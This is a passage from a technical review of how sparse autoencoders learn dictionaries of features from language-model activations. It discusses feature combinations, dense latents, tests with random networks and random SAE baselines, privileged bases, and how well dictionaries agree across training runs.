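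We would expect this result if the loss shapes real dictionaries, but it is weak evidence for that. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet it without being optimal. The pairwise test is also easy to pass because it depends on a maximum. If a "labrador" latent fired on a single sentence about the Canadian region of Labrador while the "dog" latent was off, that could be enough for the pair to pass. A network whose features rarely formed strict hierarchies would also produce few violations. The test is more useful as a quick way to flag a dictionary that no longer fits the data it is used on.

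### Combinations of independent properties

The loss can also favour merging properties that have no hierarchical relation, as in the earlier case of two vectors 120 degrees apart that often appear together. Suppose a network stores "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and a blue square is the sum of the two. With one latent for each property, reconstructing a blue square incurs an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A third latent along the diagonal can reconstruct it alone, with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents favours the combined latent even more, since it falls from 2 to 1.

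The two separate latents still satisfy Dorrell's condition, because each property also occurs without the other, and no small change to them would lower the loss. But a dictionary with spare latents has a lower loss if it uses one for blue squares, since the "blue" latent then no longer needs to fire on them. The same argument applies to every combination that occurs. With ten colours and ten shapes, a latent for each combination would take 100 latents, compared with 20 for the separate properties.

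Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024) raised this problem and added that common combinations might leave rare properties without a latent. Suppose that "blue" and "square" each occur in 10% of inputs, independently, so that 1% of inputs contain both. A third property, also of strength 1, occurs alone in 0.1% of inputs. If the dictionary has only three latents, the third can represent either the rare property or blue squares. Under the loss from earlier, representing blue squares gives a lower total loss when λ is above about 0.16, because it lowers the loss slightly on 1% of inputs while causing a large error on only 0.1%. Till notes that lowering λ may bring the rare property back, but would make the codes less sparse.

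Replacing the L1 penalty does not remove the problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that BatchTopK SAEs mix correlated features when too few latents are allowed to be active, because mixing improves the reconstruction. It also reports mixed latents when too many are allowed.

### The dispute over toy data

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tried to demonstrate the preference for combinations in the smallest possible setting. Each input contained one feature from each of two pairs, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. A toy network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, storing the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other. SAEs trained on these compressed inputs mostly learned the diagonals, one for each combination of a colour and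 a shape, and changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty did not fix this.

A commenter on the post argued that this result was a success. The SAE receives only points in a plane, and a different set of features could have generated the same points, so the data don't identify which set the researchers intended. Another commenter added that the diagonals were the main axes of the data, so we should expect an SAE to learn them. Evan Anders, the post's first author, agreed that the features in the first dataset were not the ones the post had claimed.

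The variance in these datasets is the same in every direction, as it was for the three vectors at 120 degrees, so the second commenter was not quite right to call the diagonals principal components. The diagonals differ from other directions in their L1 penalty. The table gives the average penalty for strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, if the toy network preserves them.

| Data | Cost along the original features | Cost along the diagonals |
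|---|---|---|
| A colour and a shape, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| A colour and a shape, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| As above, but 75% of inputs have only a colour or only a shape | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In the first two cases the SAEs found the directions with the lower penalty. In the third, the original features have the lower penalty, but Anders and colleagues found that the SAEs did not learn them reliably, so the failure comes from the optimisation rather than the loss. Till made a related point in the comments about the first experiment, where few of the SAEs came close to the exact diagonals. Such failures may be less common in larger problems, since another participant recalled that tests by Sharkey and colleagues, with many more features and dimensions, had recovered the original features.

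The objection is convincing for these datasets, since "wrong" meant only "different from the generating labels". It is weaker for a language model, where later layers read the activations and might read the colour and the shape separately. The network's computation would then distinguish between the two sets of axes even though the SAE's training data did not. Anders also worried that a dictionary might contain latents for "the" in several contexts but none for "the" itself, and that nobody would know how to recover the general latent from the specific ones.

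### The limit of very wide dictionaries

The argument for blue squares applies to any input that activates two latents with different directions. A new latent that points in the direction of the input reconstructs it equally well with a lower sparsity penalty. If the number of latents is unlimited, an optimal dictionary therefore has at most one active latent per input.

Inputs can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray starting at the SAE's constant b. As λ approaches zero, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. For larger λ, inputs within λ/2 of b activate no latents, because representing them would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would remove from the error. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only four latents fired, one for each arm.

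Splitting ends when every ray has its own latent. This fits both Dorrell's paper, which says that splitting goes on indefinitely, and Dorrell's conference abstract, which says that larger SAEs can stop splitting. The cross has four rays, so splitting stops at four latents. A language model's activations vary in thousands of dimensions, and two different passages will almost never lie on exactly the same ray, so splitting would end only at close to one latent per token of text. Such a latent would have an exact description (the passage in which it fires), but nobody would call it a concept. Real SAEs are far from this limit, and their one-step encoders could not produce such codes for billions of inputs. Still, the limit means that the loss does not favour any particular level of detail. The researcher sets that level by choosing the number of latents and the sparsity setting.

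### Dense latents

A property that is nearly always present fits badly into a sparse code. For example, a variable might rise evenly from 0 to 10 over the course of a sentence and be stored along one direction. A single latent that represents it starting from 0 has an average activation of 5. If b moves to the middle of the range, one latent can represent values above 5 and another, pointing the opposite way, can represent values below 5, which reduces the average total activation to 2.5.

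For data along a single line, Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary never needs more than these two latents, even if the values form several clusters. The best b for small λ is the median. If the variable sits at its lowest value on more than half of all inputs, the median is that value and one latent is enough. If it is active more than half the time, the dictionary generally splits it into two opposed latents, each of which is active on at most half of the inputs. (The exception is a variable that sits at its highest value more than half the time, where one latent pointing downwards will do.)

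Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, in SAEs for Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors. Dorrell notes that these pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can take negative values, which supports the view that SAEs split one direction into two latents because activations can't be negative.

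The underlying variables seem to come from the network. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

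Many dense latents turned out to track something identifiable:

- Some follow the token's position in the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
- Some are related to parts of speech, and others raise or lower the scores of tokens that share a first letter. Of the 100 tokens most affected by one such latent, 98 began with R.
- Some lie along directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.
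- Some lie almost entirely within the first few principal components of the activations.

Another group of latents has no fixed meaning that anyone has found. One pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and asked a language model to judge which of the two latents the resulting text matched. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when it compared the text with examples from the same context, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other contexts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions may work like registers that track whatever the current topic is, though they could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe. If the directions do work this way, no single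 description will fit these latents in all texts, even though the network uses the directions.

Dense latents can reflect both the network and the SAE's training objective. For example, the network represents position in a sentence as a variable, which the SAE splits into an "early" latent and a "late" latent.

### The geometry that each encoder assumes

Dorrell's analysis leaves out the encoder, which also imposes restrictions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies these through a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent fires. For a latent to respond to a single concept, its receptive field must be able to take the shape of the region that the concept occupies.

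A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when a dot product exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. A TopK latent's receptive field depends on the other latents and consists of wedges that widen away from the origin, so it can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But because k is fixed, TopK suits only concepts that all need the same number of latents.

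Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In the first test, they placed some clusters in two dimensions near the origin, where no straight line could separate them from the others. They measured how well latents detected each cluster by F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster far from the origin and at most 0.5 on one near it. In the second test, five clusters in 128 dimensions varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so no small k worked for all five.

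They then designed an encoder called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. Its best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first test. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, it also had the most selective latents for ten image classes, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and petrol pumps.

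These results show that two SAEs with similar reconstruction and sparsity can find different things in the same activations. They do not show that SpaDE's latents are more faithful to the network. Hindupur and colleagues chose mutually exclusive clusters as their concepts, which favours an encoder designed to separate clusters. They caution that SpaDE itself assumes that concepts are some distance apart. A network that adds up several features at once may have no such clusters. Some known representations, like the circle of weekdays, do not fit neatly as either separate clusters or sums of features.

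Costa and Tolooshams (2026) show in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that the encoder also affects the angles between decoder directions. Suppose an encoder must use the decoder's own unit vectors and adds no constants. For the active latents, it maps an activation Df to the code DᵀDf, which equals f for every f only if those latents' directions are perpendicular. Training therefore pushes latents that fire together towards right angles. An encoder with constants or its own weights can correct for overlaps, so the directions need not be perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams found these patterns in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. A right angle between two latents' directions may thus reflect the encoder's design and be little evidence of how the network relates two concepts.

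### From exclusive categories to nameable latents

If an L1 penalty and a ban on negative activations push dictionaries towards mutually exclusive categories, they might partly explain why the latents are interpretable. This is an inference, since none of the works above tests it.

Everyday nouns mostly name groups that exclude one another at a given level of detail. An animal is a dog or a cat, and a passage is in French or in Korean. A latent that fires only on a compact group of similar inputs is therefore easy to name. The BERT experiment described earlier suggests that similar sentences lie close together in activation space. An SAE trained on such activations could learn latents for groups of similar texts, and people could name many of those groups whether or not the network represented each one as a separate feature. Absorption would even help in some cases, since "labrador" is an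 easier label than "whatever distinguishes labradors from other dogs".

But the preference for exclusive categories cannot fully explain why latents are interpretable. The loss favours groups whose activations share a direction, whatever else the members have in common. If activations clustered texts by some arbitrary code, an SAE would learn exclusive latents that nobody could name. This may be true of some of the latents in which Kim and colleagues found no coherent pattern. Exclusivity can also make latents harder to describe. For example, a short label for the words beginning with "sta" needs an exception. And dense latents for position or first letters can be described even though they aren't categories in the usual sense.

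The objective can explain why latents look like categories, but only if texts with a shared meaning already have activations that are close together. The network may have learned to produce this similarity, or the texts may have been similar before the network processed them. If similarity between the texts is enough, an SAE trained on the activations of a network with random weights should also have many latents that people can name.

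## Whether the meaning comes from the network, the data or the scoring

If an SAE had 16 times as many latents as the activation space has dimensions, and half the latents were interpretable, there would be eight interpretable directions per dimension. One participant in an online discussion of SAEs called this clear evidence of superposition. Another replied with a thought experiment in which an SAE finds many interpretable latents, but the network doesn't compute with any of them.

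### A model that draws animals

A hypothetical model draws whatever animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers process the request and summarise it in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into a picture. These later layers contain only geometric steps that depend on the fifty numbers, and nothing specific to any one animal. Someone who set the numbers by hand to suit a unicorn would get a drawing of a unicorn, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

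Suppose someone trains an SAE on the drawing layers, using requests for several hundred kinds of animal. It would probably learn one latent for giraffes and another for elephants, and a larger dictionary might add one for fat giraffes. The L1 penalty favours these latents for the same reason it favours a latent for blue squares. If the fifty numbers all have strength 1 along perpendicular directions, describing a giraffe with fifty latents incurs a penalty of 50, while using a single latent along the giraffe's activation incurs √50, or about 7. Anyone who wanted to know how the model draws would still need the fifty numbers. But because the animal latents would be easy to name and would outnumber the fifty dimensions, the model would seem to store hundreds of animals in superposition.

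In this example, sparsity conflicts with reuse. A network can describe many animals with a few variables like size and furriness, because every animal has both and the two can combine freely. But an SAE is trained to find variables that are usually zero.

A third participant objected that a language model does many unrelated things and only about one of them at a time. It rarely has to represent the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the current position in a computer program all at once. Variables that are always active within one task are therefore still inactive on most text. The dictionary is also limited in size, so an SAE that has to cover every task may use fifty latents for animals instead of a thousand. This makes the problem less severe for language models, but in a large dictionary a common task could still get a latent for each case.

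In this example, the requests already fall into groups before the model processes them. Almost any network that kept requests for giraffes apart from requests for elephants would give an SAE the same groups to find. Researchers can test how far such groups in the data explain interpretable latents by training SAEs on untrained networks.

### Networks with random weights

Early tests suggested that interpretable latents depend on the network being trained. Bricken and colleagues found that SAE latents were much less interpretable when their one-layer model had random weights. In an online discussion, a researcher reported a similar test on Pythia-70M. Most latents from the random network fired on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones each fired on a single token, such as "man".

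Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by Gaussian noise, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a model randomised in the same way except for its trained input embeddings and output matrix
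- the model at "step 0", with the random weights it had before training
- a control with trained weights but a new random embedding for every occurrence of every token, so that a word never has a consistent vector

They trained TopK SAEs on each version's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. For each SAE, they computed fuzz scores for 100 latents, which measure how well a language model can judge whether marked tokens fit a latent's description. Random guessing scores 0.5.

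On the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, consistent with the earlier tests. This gap narrowed as the models grew. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave qualitatively similar results.

Dictionary size may help explain this trend. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs had 64 latents per dimension. The smallest model's SAEs therefore had about 33,000 latents each, too few for one per token, while the largest model's had about 262,000, or about five per token. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that latents in larger SAEs are more specific, which makes them easier to describe.

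The control shows that the judge did not accept just any description. Descriptions of the control's latents were typically lists such as "prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions", and they did not predict when the latents were active. Lenient scoring alone therefore cannot explain the high scores on random networks, so the random weights must preserve some structure in the text.

### How sparse structure survives random weights

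Text is sparse before any network processes it, since a word like "serendipitous" is absent from nearly every passage. A linear map preserves this kind of structure. If an input is a sum of a few components, x = Dz with z mostly zero, then multiplying it by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which is a sum of the same components along new directions. In a transformer, the token's embedding also remains one of the terms in the residual stream, however random the layers that add to it. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "serendipitous" in a network that has never learned anything about the word.

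Networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments on a small random network with a ReLU. Three sparse features compressed into two dimensions form distinct arms when plotted. These arms were still visible in the network's output, with fewer points between them. In a larger test with 512 features in 256 dimensions, SAEs described the structured inputs much more sparsely than Gaussian noise at the same reconstruction quality. The difference was small after both had passed through the random network. So random networks may create sparse structure as well as preserve it, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

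Sparsity created by the network would make latents interpretable only if it corresponded to something in the text. The control's latents were also sparse, with 32 active at a time, but nobody could describe them. The random networks have a consistent vector for each token, which the control lacks.

If this explanation is right, random networks should do worse on data whose meaningful properties are not already sparse in the input. In chess, for example, a useful concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once does not correspond to any one symbol in the record of a game. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess models than from random ones.

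A random network represents which token it received, so an SAE can correctly find a direction for "serendipitous" in it. The experiment challenges the inference that a high average score means the network learned the features. The paper's first version was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, while the title of the ICLR 2026 version is about the scores. Heap and colleagues say that their results do not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find learned features.

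### Single tokens and broader concepts

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained from random networks. For each latent, they took the passages that activate it most, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. A latent that fires only on "record" has an entropy of zero, and the entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. The entropy increased from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, which suggests that most latents in random networks detect only one or a few tokens.

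The paper prints two randomly chosen latents from each of eight layers of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each average below covers only eight latents, so it is rough.

| Network | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully random | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
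| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers of this sample, the trained network's latents score lower than those of the random networks because they respond to more varied tokens, which makes them harder to describe.

Heap and colleagues found latents with both high entropy and a high score only in the trained network. The combination is the useful evidence, because the control also has high entropy. For example, one latent in layer 20 has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. It fires on parts of surnames, and the printed passages mention Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. By contrast, a latent in layer 24 of the fully random network scores 0.96 but fires only on "vegetables".

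Entropy is still a crude measure of abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A latent in layer 8 of the trained network fires on "you" where a text gives the reader advice or options. Its entropy is only 0.06, although recognising advice takes context. A latent that fires on three spellings of one word would have a higher entropy, even though it does something simpler.

The printed sample also contains descriptions that scored well despite fitting their passages badly, so a score near 1 evidently does not guarantee a sensible label. In the fully random network, the description "polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.95 for a latent that, in the printed passages, fires on the letters "cou" in "couple" and in the French "parcourez". In the trained network, "words starting with 'Re'", often to indicate repetition, scored 0.96 for a latent that fires inside surnames such as Kreep and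 Kreikas. The sample shows only five passages for each latent, so the descriptions may fit other passages better.

The entropy results are good evidence that training adds something to what SAEs find, but they don't show whether the network uses the latents as its variables. In the animal-drawing model, a "giraffe" latent could fire on "giraffe", "the tallest animal" and "the one with the long neck". It would have high entropy and a high score, and a random network would probably lack it, yet the drawing layers would compute with fifty other numbers.

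### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test the scores is to keep the network as it is and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues did this for layers 12 and 19 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and layer 16 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their SAEs had 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

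- With a **frozen decoder**, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder is again free.
- With a **frozen encoder**, each latent reads the activation along a fixed random direction. Training adjusts the latent's threshold and its decoder direction.

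The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma. Probing measures how well the latents most associated with a property, such as the language of a text, predict that property.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
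| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The two fully frozen versions reconstruct much worse than the trained SAE. They do somewhat better with JumpReLU, each explaining about 0.6 of the variance, but the trained SAE explains 0.85. The soft-frozen decoder comes much closer to the trained SAE.

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The score is accuracy on 50 activating and 50 random inactive passages per latent, averaged over 200 latents, so guessing would give 0.5. The descriptions reflect what the encoder detects, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn, so its high score does not show that random latents are interpretable. But a latent can pass this test even if training has only partly chosen its decoder direction, which is a problem for anyone who uses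 the score to certify a dictionary.

The frozen encoder is a more direct test of whether random latents look meaningful. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained average was 0.90. Training the encoder clearly makes latents easier to describe, but a substantial share score well without it. With 160 of 73,728 latents active on a typical token, each latent fires on average on about 0.2% of tokens, the ones furthest along its random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences furthest along a random direction in BERT often shared a topic, and the same clustering could explain many of the high-scoring latents.

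### What random directions can reconstruct

Random decoder directions explain more than half of the variance, but much of that follows from the number of directions available. For any activation in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the overlaps with random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or 1/48. The largest 160 of 73,728 overlaps average about 3.1 standard deviations, or 0.065.

Adding up those 160 directions gives a vector with a component of about 10.5 along the activation. The parts at right angles to the activation are random and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √160, or 12.6. Scaled to the best length, the sum explains

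10.5² / (10.5² + 12.6²) ≈ 0.41

of the activation's variation around the SAE's constant b. The result does not depend on whether the activations have any structure at all. A similar calculation for the Llama layer, which has 4,096 dimensions, gives about 0.30.

Korznikov and colleagues' results are close to these values. When the frozen decoder directions were uniformly random, the SAEs explained 0.40–0.46 of the variance on the two Gemma layers and 0.27–0.29 on the Llama layer. A trained encoder did little better than picking the directions with the largest overlaps. The higher value in the table, 0.57, comes from random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so those directions already contained some information about the network.

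The baseline for reconstruction is therefore high in dictionaries of this size, but fully trained SAEs score far above it. This suggests that they learn real structure in the activations, but it isn't evidence that each latent matches one feature.

### The other tests

A large dictionary also raises probing scores, because the best of 73,728 latents for a given property may correlate with it by luck. With this selection, the frozen encoder's random directions scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for a trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing.

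In the causal editing test, a researcher replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a learned rule to choose which ones. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails completely on the first measure and succeeds completely on the second.

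On this scale, the frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is close to the score for doing nothing. The test could also barely distinguish between SAEs on the other two layers, where fully trained ones scored only 0.51 to 0.53. In one failed run on Llama, a frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and its latents predicted properties no better than chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Close scores on these layers are therefore weak evidence about the quality of random directions.

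Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but their headline figures use the best baseline for each test. The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing figure of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen one. In their significance tests, trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

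They present the work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and recommend training the three baselines alongside any newly proposed SAE. The results support that reading better than the claim that training adds nothing. Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks supports this reading too, since it also found that scores vary between repeated evaluations of the same SAE.

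### What a cosine limit of 0.8 allows

The soft-frozen decoder is the most surprising result, since it nearly matches full training on reconstruction and matches it on editing. After watching a JumpReLU SAE train, Korznikov and colleagues chose how far to let the decoder directions move. At 5% of the training steps, most of that SAE's decoder directions had barely moved, but it already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end. The researchers suggest that SAEs achieve most of their reconstruction by slightly adjusting random directions, without finding new ones.

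To support this, they calculate that the probability of a given feature in Gemma's activation space lying within reach of any latent under the limit is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A latent therefore has practically no chance of aligning fully with a feature, but it can still move a long way towards one. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. The final direction can be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular unit vector, and training can make that vector point almost exactly along a feature. The resulting overlap of 0.6 with the feature is nearly 30 times what a random direction typically has in this space.

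Several such latents together could represent a feature well. If ten latents each have an overlap of 0.6 with the same feature and their remaining parts are random, their sum has an overlap of about 0.92 with it. Korznikov and colleagues consider whether SAEs represent concepts through groups of latents, and respond that researchers label and edit latents one at a time. Their probing results also give the idea little support. The soft-frozen SAE was 0.06 behind the trained one when the probe used one latent and 0.13 behind when it used five, but the gap should have narrowed if groups of its latents represented concepts well.

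Directions that stay near their random starting points can still contain much of what training found in the activations. With uniformly random directions frozen in place, the BatchTopK SAE explained 0.43 of the variance. Letting each direction move up to 18 degrees, a tighter limit of 0.95, raised this to 0.69. The limit of 0.8 raised it to 0.79, compared with 0.85 for full training. The first 18 degrees of learned movement therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap between frozen directions and full training.

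Such directions would still be a poor guide to the network's features. If latents in two SAEs started from different random directions and moved as far as the limit allows towards the same feature, their cosine similarity with each other would be only about 0.36. Both SAEs could reconstruct the activations well and score well, but their dictionaries would contain different directions for the same feature.

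## What a privileged basis is, and whether retraining gives the same dictionary

Training can move an ordinary SAE's directions freely, unlike those of the soft-frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained, so retraining could in principle produce the same dictionary every time. If it doesn't, some of the directions depend on the random numbers that training started from, and it would be hard to call those directions privileged. But "privileged" has several senses, and retraining an SAE tests only some of them.

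### Sources of privilege

A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately can make the units' axes privileged, and so can the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps running statistics for each weight and uses them to scale that weight's updates. Its behaviour therefore depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, whereas plain gradient descent would behave the same way if those coordinates were rotated.

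The distribution of the activations can also single out directions. In the earlier example of three vectors at 120 degrees, the data points lay only along those vectors, even though nothing about the units favoured those directions.

Finally, the rest of the network may use only some directions. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda's extended comment on Bricken and colleagues, describes an extreme case. In his one-layer model, 2,048 neurons feed into a 512-dimensional space. The matrix between them must discard at least 1,536 dimensions, so neuron activity along those dimensions cannot affect the output.

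A standard SAE is trained only on activations, so it can reveal only directions that stand out in their distribution. The architecture and the later computation influence those directions only if they affect that distribution. An SAE will also learn patterns that no later layer can read. Nanda found that a significant fraction of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors lay in dimensions that the network discards. To show that the network's computation privileges a direction, researchers have to change activations along it and observe the output.

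### Evidence that neuron axes are partly privileged

Researchers can test whether a set of axes stands out without interpreting any of them. One measure is the kurtosis of a vector's entries, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. For 2,048 entries, the kurtosis is 1 if half of them are +1 and half are −1, about 3 if they follow a bell curve, and about 2,000 if only one differs from zero. The entries of a random direction approximately follow a bell curve, so a value well above 3 means the vector is concentrated on a few axes more than chance would explain.

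Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied this test to the residual stream and found evidence of special axes where theory predicted none. Theory predicted none because rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices around it leaves the model's function unchanged, as with the word embeddings described earlier. In a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20–60 coordinates with extreme values, and the kurtosis of the activations was far above 3. A random rotation reduced the kurtosis to almost exactly 3.

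To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues replaced the model's normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike, but the extreme values remained. Rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, which made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. They also trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values appeared along the axes that the layers used for their calculations instead of those of the stream. They concluded that the model does not need special coordinates and that training with Adam most likely produced them. A small language model trained with plain gradient descent did not develop them.

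We have more reason to expect privileged axes where each unit has its own nonlinearity. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons and measured how widely each decoder direction spreads over them. Excluding latents that almost never fire, about 4% of the directions depended mainly on one neuron and another 4% on two to ten. The remaining 92% were dense, meaning their ten largest weights contributed less than 35% of the sum of squared weights.

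Yet the kurtosis was above the random baseline for almost all of these latents. The ten largest weights of a random direction would make up only about 5% of the total, so a direction in which they make up 20% is dense by this definition but still far from random. The neuron axes are therefore partly privileged, although most SAE directions combine many neurons. Nanda could not rule out that the true directions are sparser and that noise makes the learned ones look dense.

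### Why a dictionary needs a rule as well as directions

In mathematics, a basis is a set of directions that gives every vector exactly one list of coordinates. An overcomplete dictionary allows infinitely many lists, so it is not a basis, and choosing one list requires a rule. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) from earlier, the activation (2, 1) can have the coordinates 2, 1 and 0, or 1, 0 and 1.41. Minimising the total activation selects the second list, which adds up to 2.41 instead of 3. Minimising the number of active latents doesn't separate the two lists, because each has two.

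In an SAE, the encoder sets each input's coordinates in the dictionary, which are its latent activations. Nelson and colleagues proved that the dictionary alone does not always determine these coordinates. They constructed a dictionary for which, given any sparse encoder, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. They therefore call an SAE identifiable only if independent training runs, given unlimited data, nearly agree on both the directions and the latent activations. They regard this as a precondition for finding a network's true features, since two very different dictionaries cannot both match the same list of features.

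### How to match two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. To compare two runs, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, and then pair the directions up. Suppose that two tiny dictionaries have these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
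| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If we pair each A latent with its nearest neighbour, both get B1 and the mean similarity is 0.85. A one-to-one assignment can use B1 only once. The best one pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a mean of 0.6. Researchers usually find the best assignment with the Hungarian algorithm. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both matching methods on real SAEs and found that the choice makes little difference.

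A mean similarity also needs a baseline, because a large dictionary contains a fairly close neighbour for any direction by chance. Among 16,384 random directions, the nearest neighbour of a given direction has a similarity of about 0.14 in 768 dimensions and about 0.34 in 128. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a mean of about 0.35 between SAEs trained on networks that solve physical equations, which would be well above chance in 768 dimensions but close to chance in 128. Many researchers instead count a latent as shared if its match has a similarity of at least 0.7, which is extremely unlikely by chance in either space.

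### Retraining with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. They called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In two SAEs trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% in larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B. The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were compared. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

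Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each latent reappears. They compared only decoder directions and called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) instead reported a mean similarity after one-to-one matching, which also counts partial matches.

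| Source | Model and layer | Latents | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward layer | 33,000 | 42% shared |
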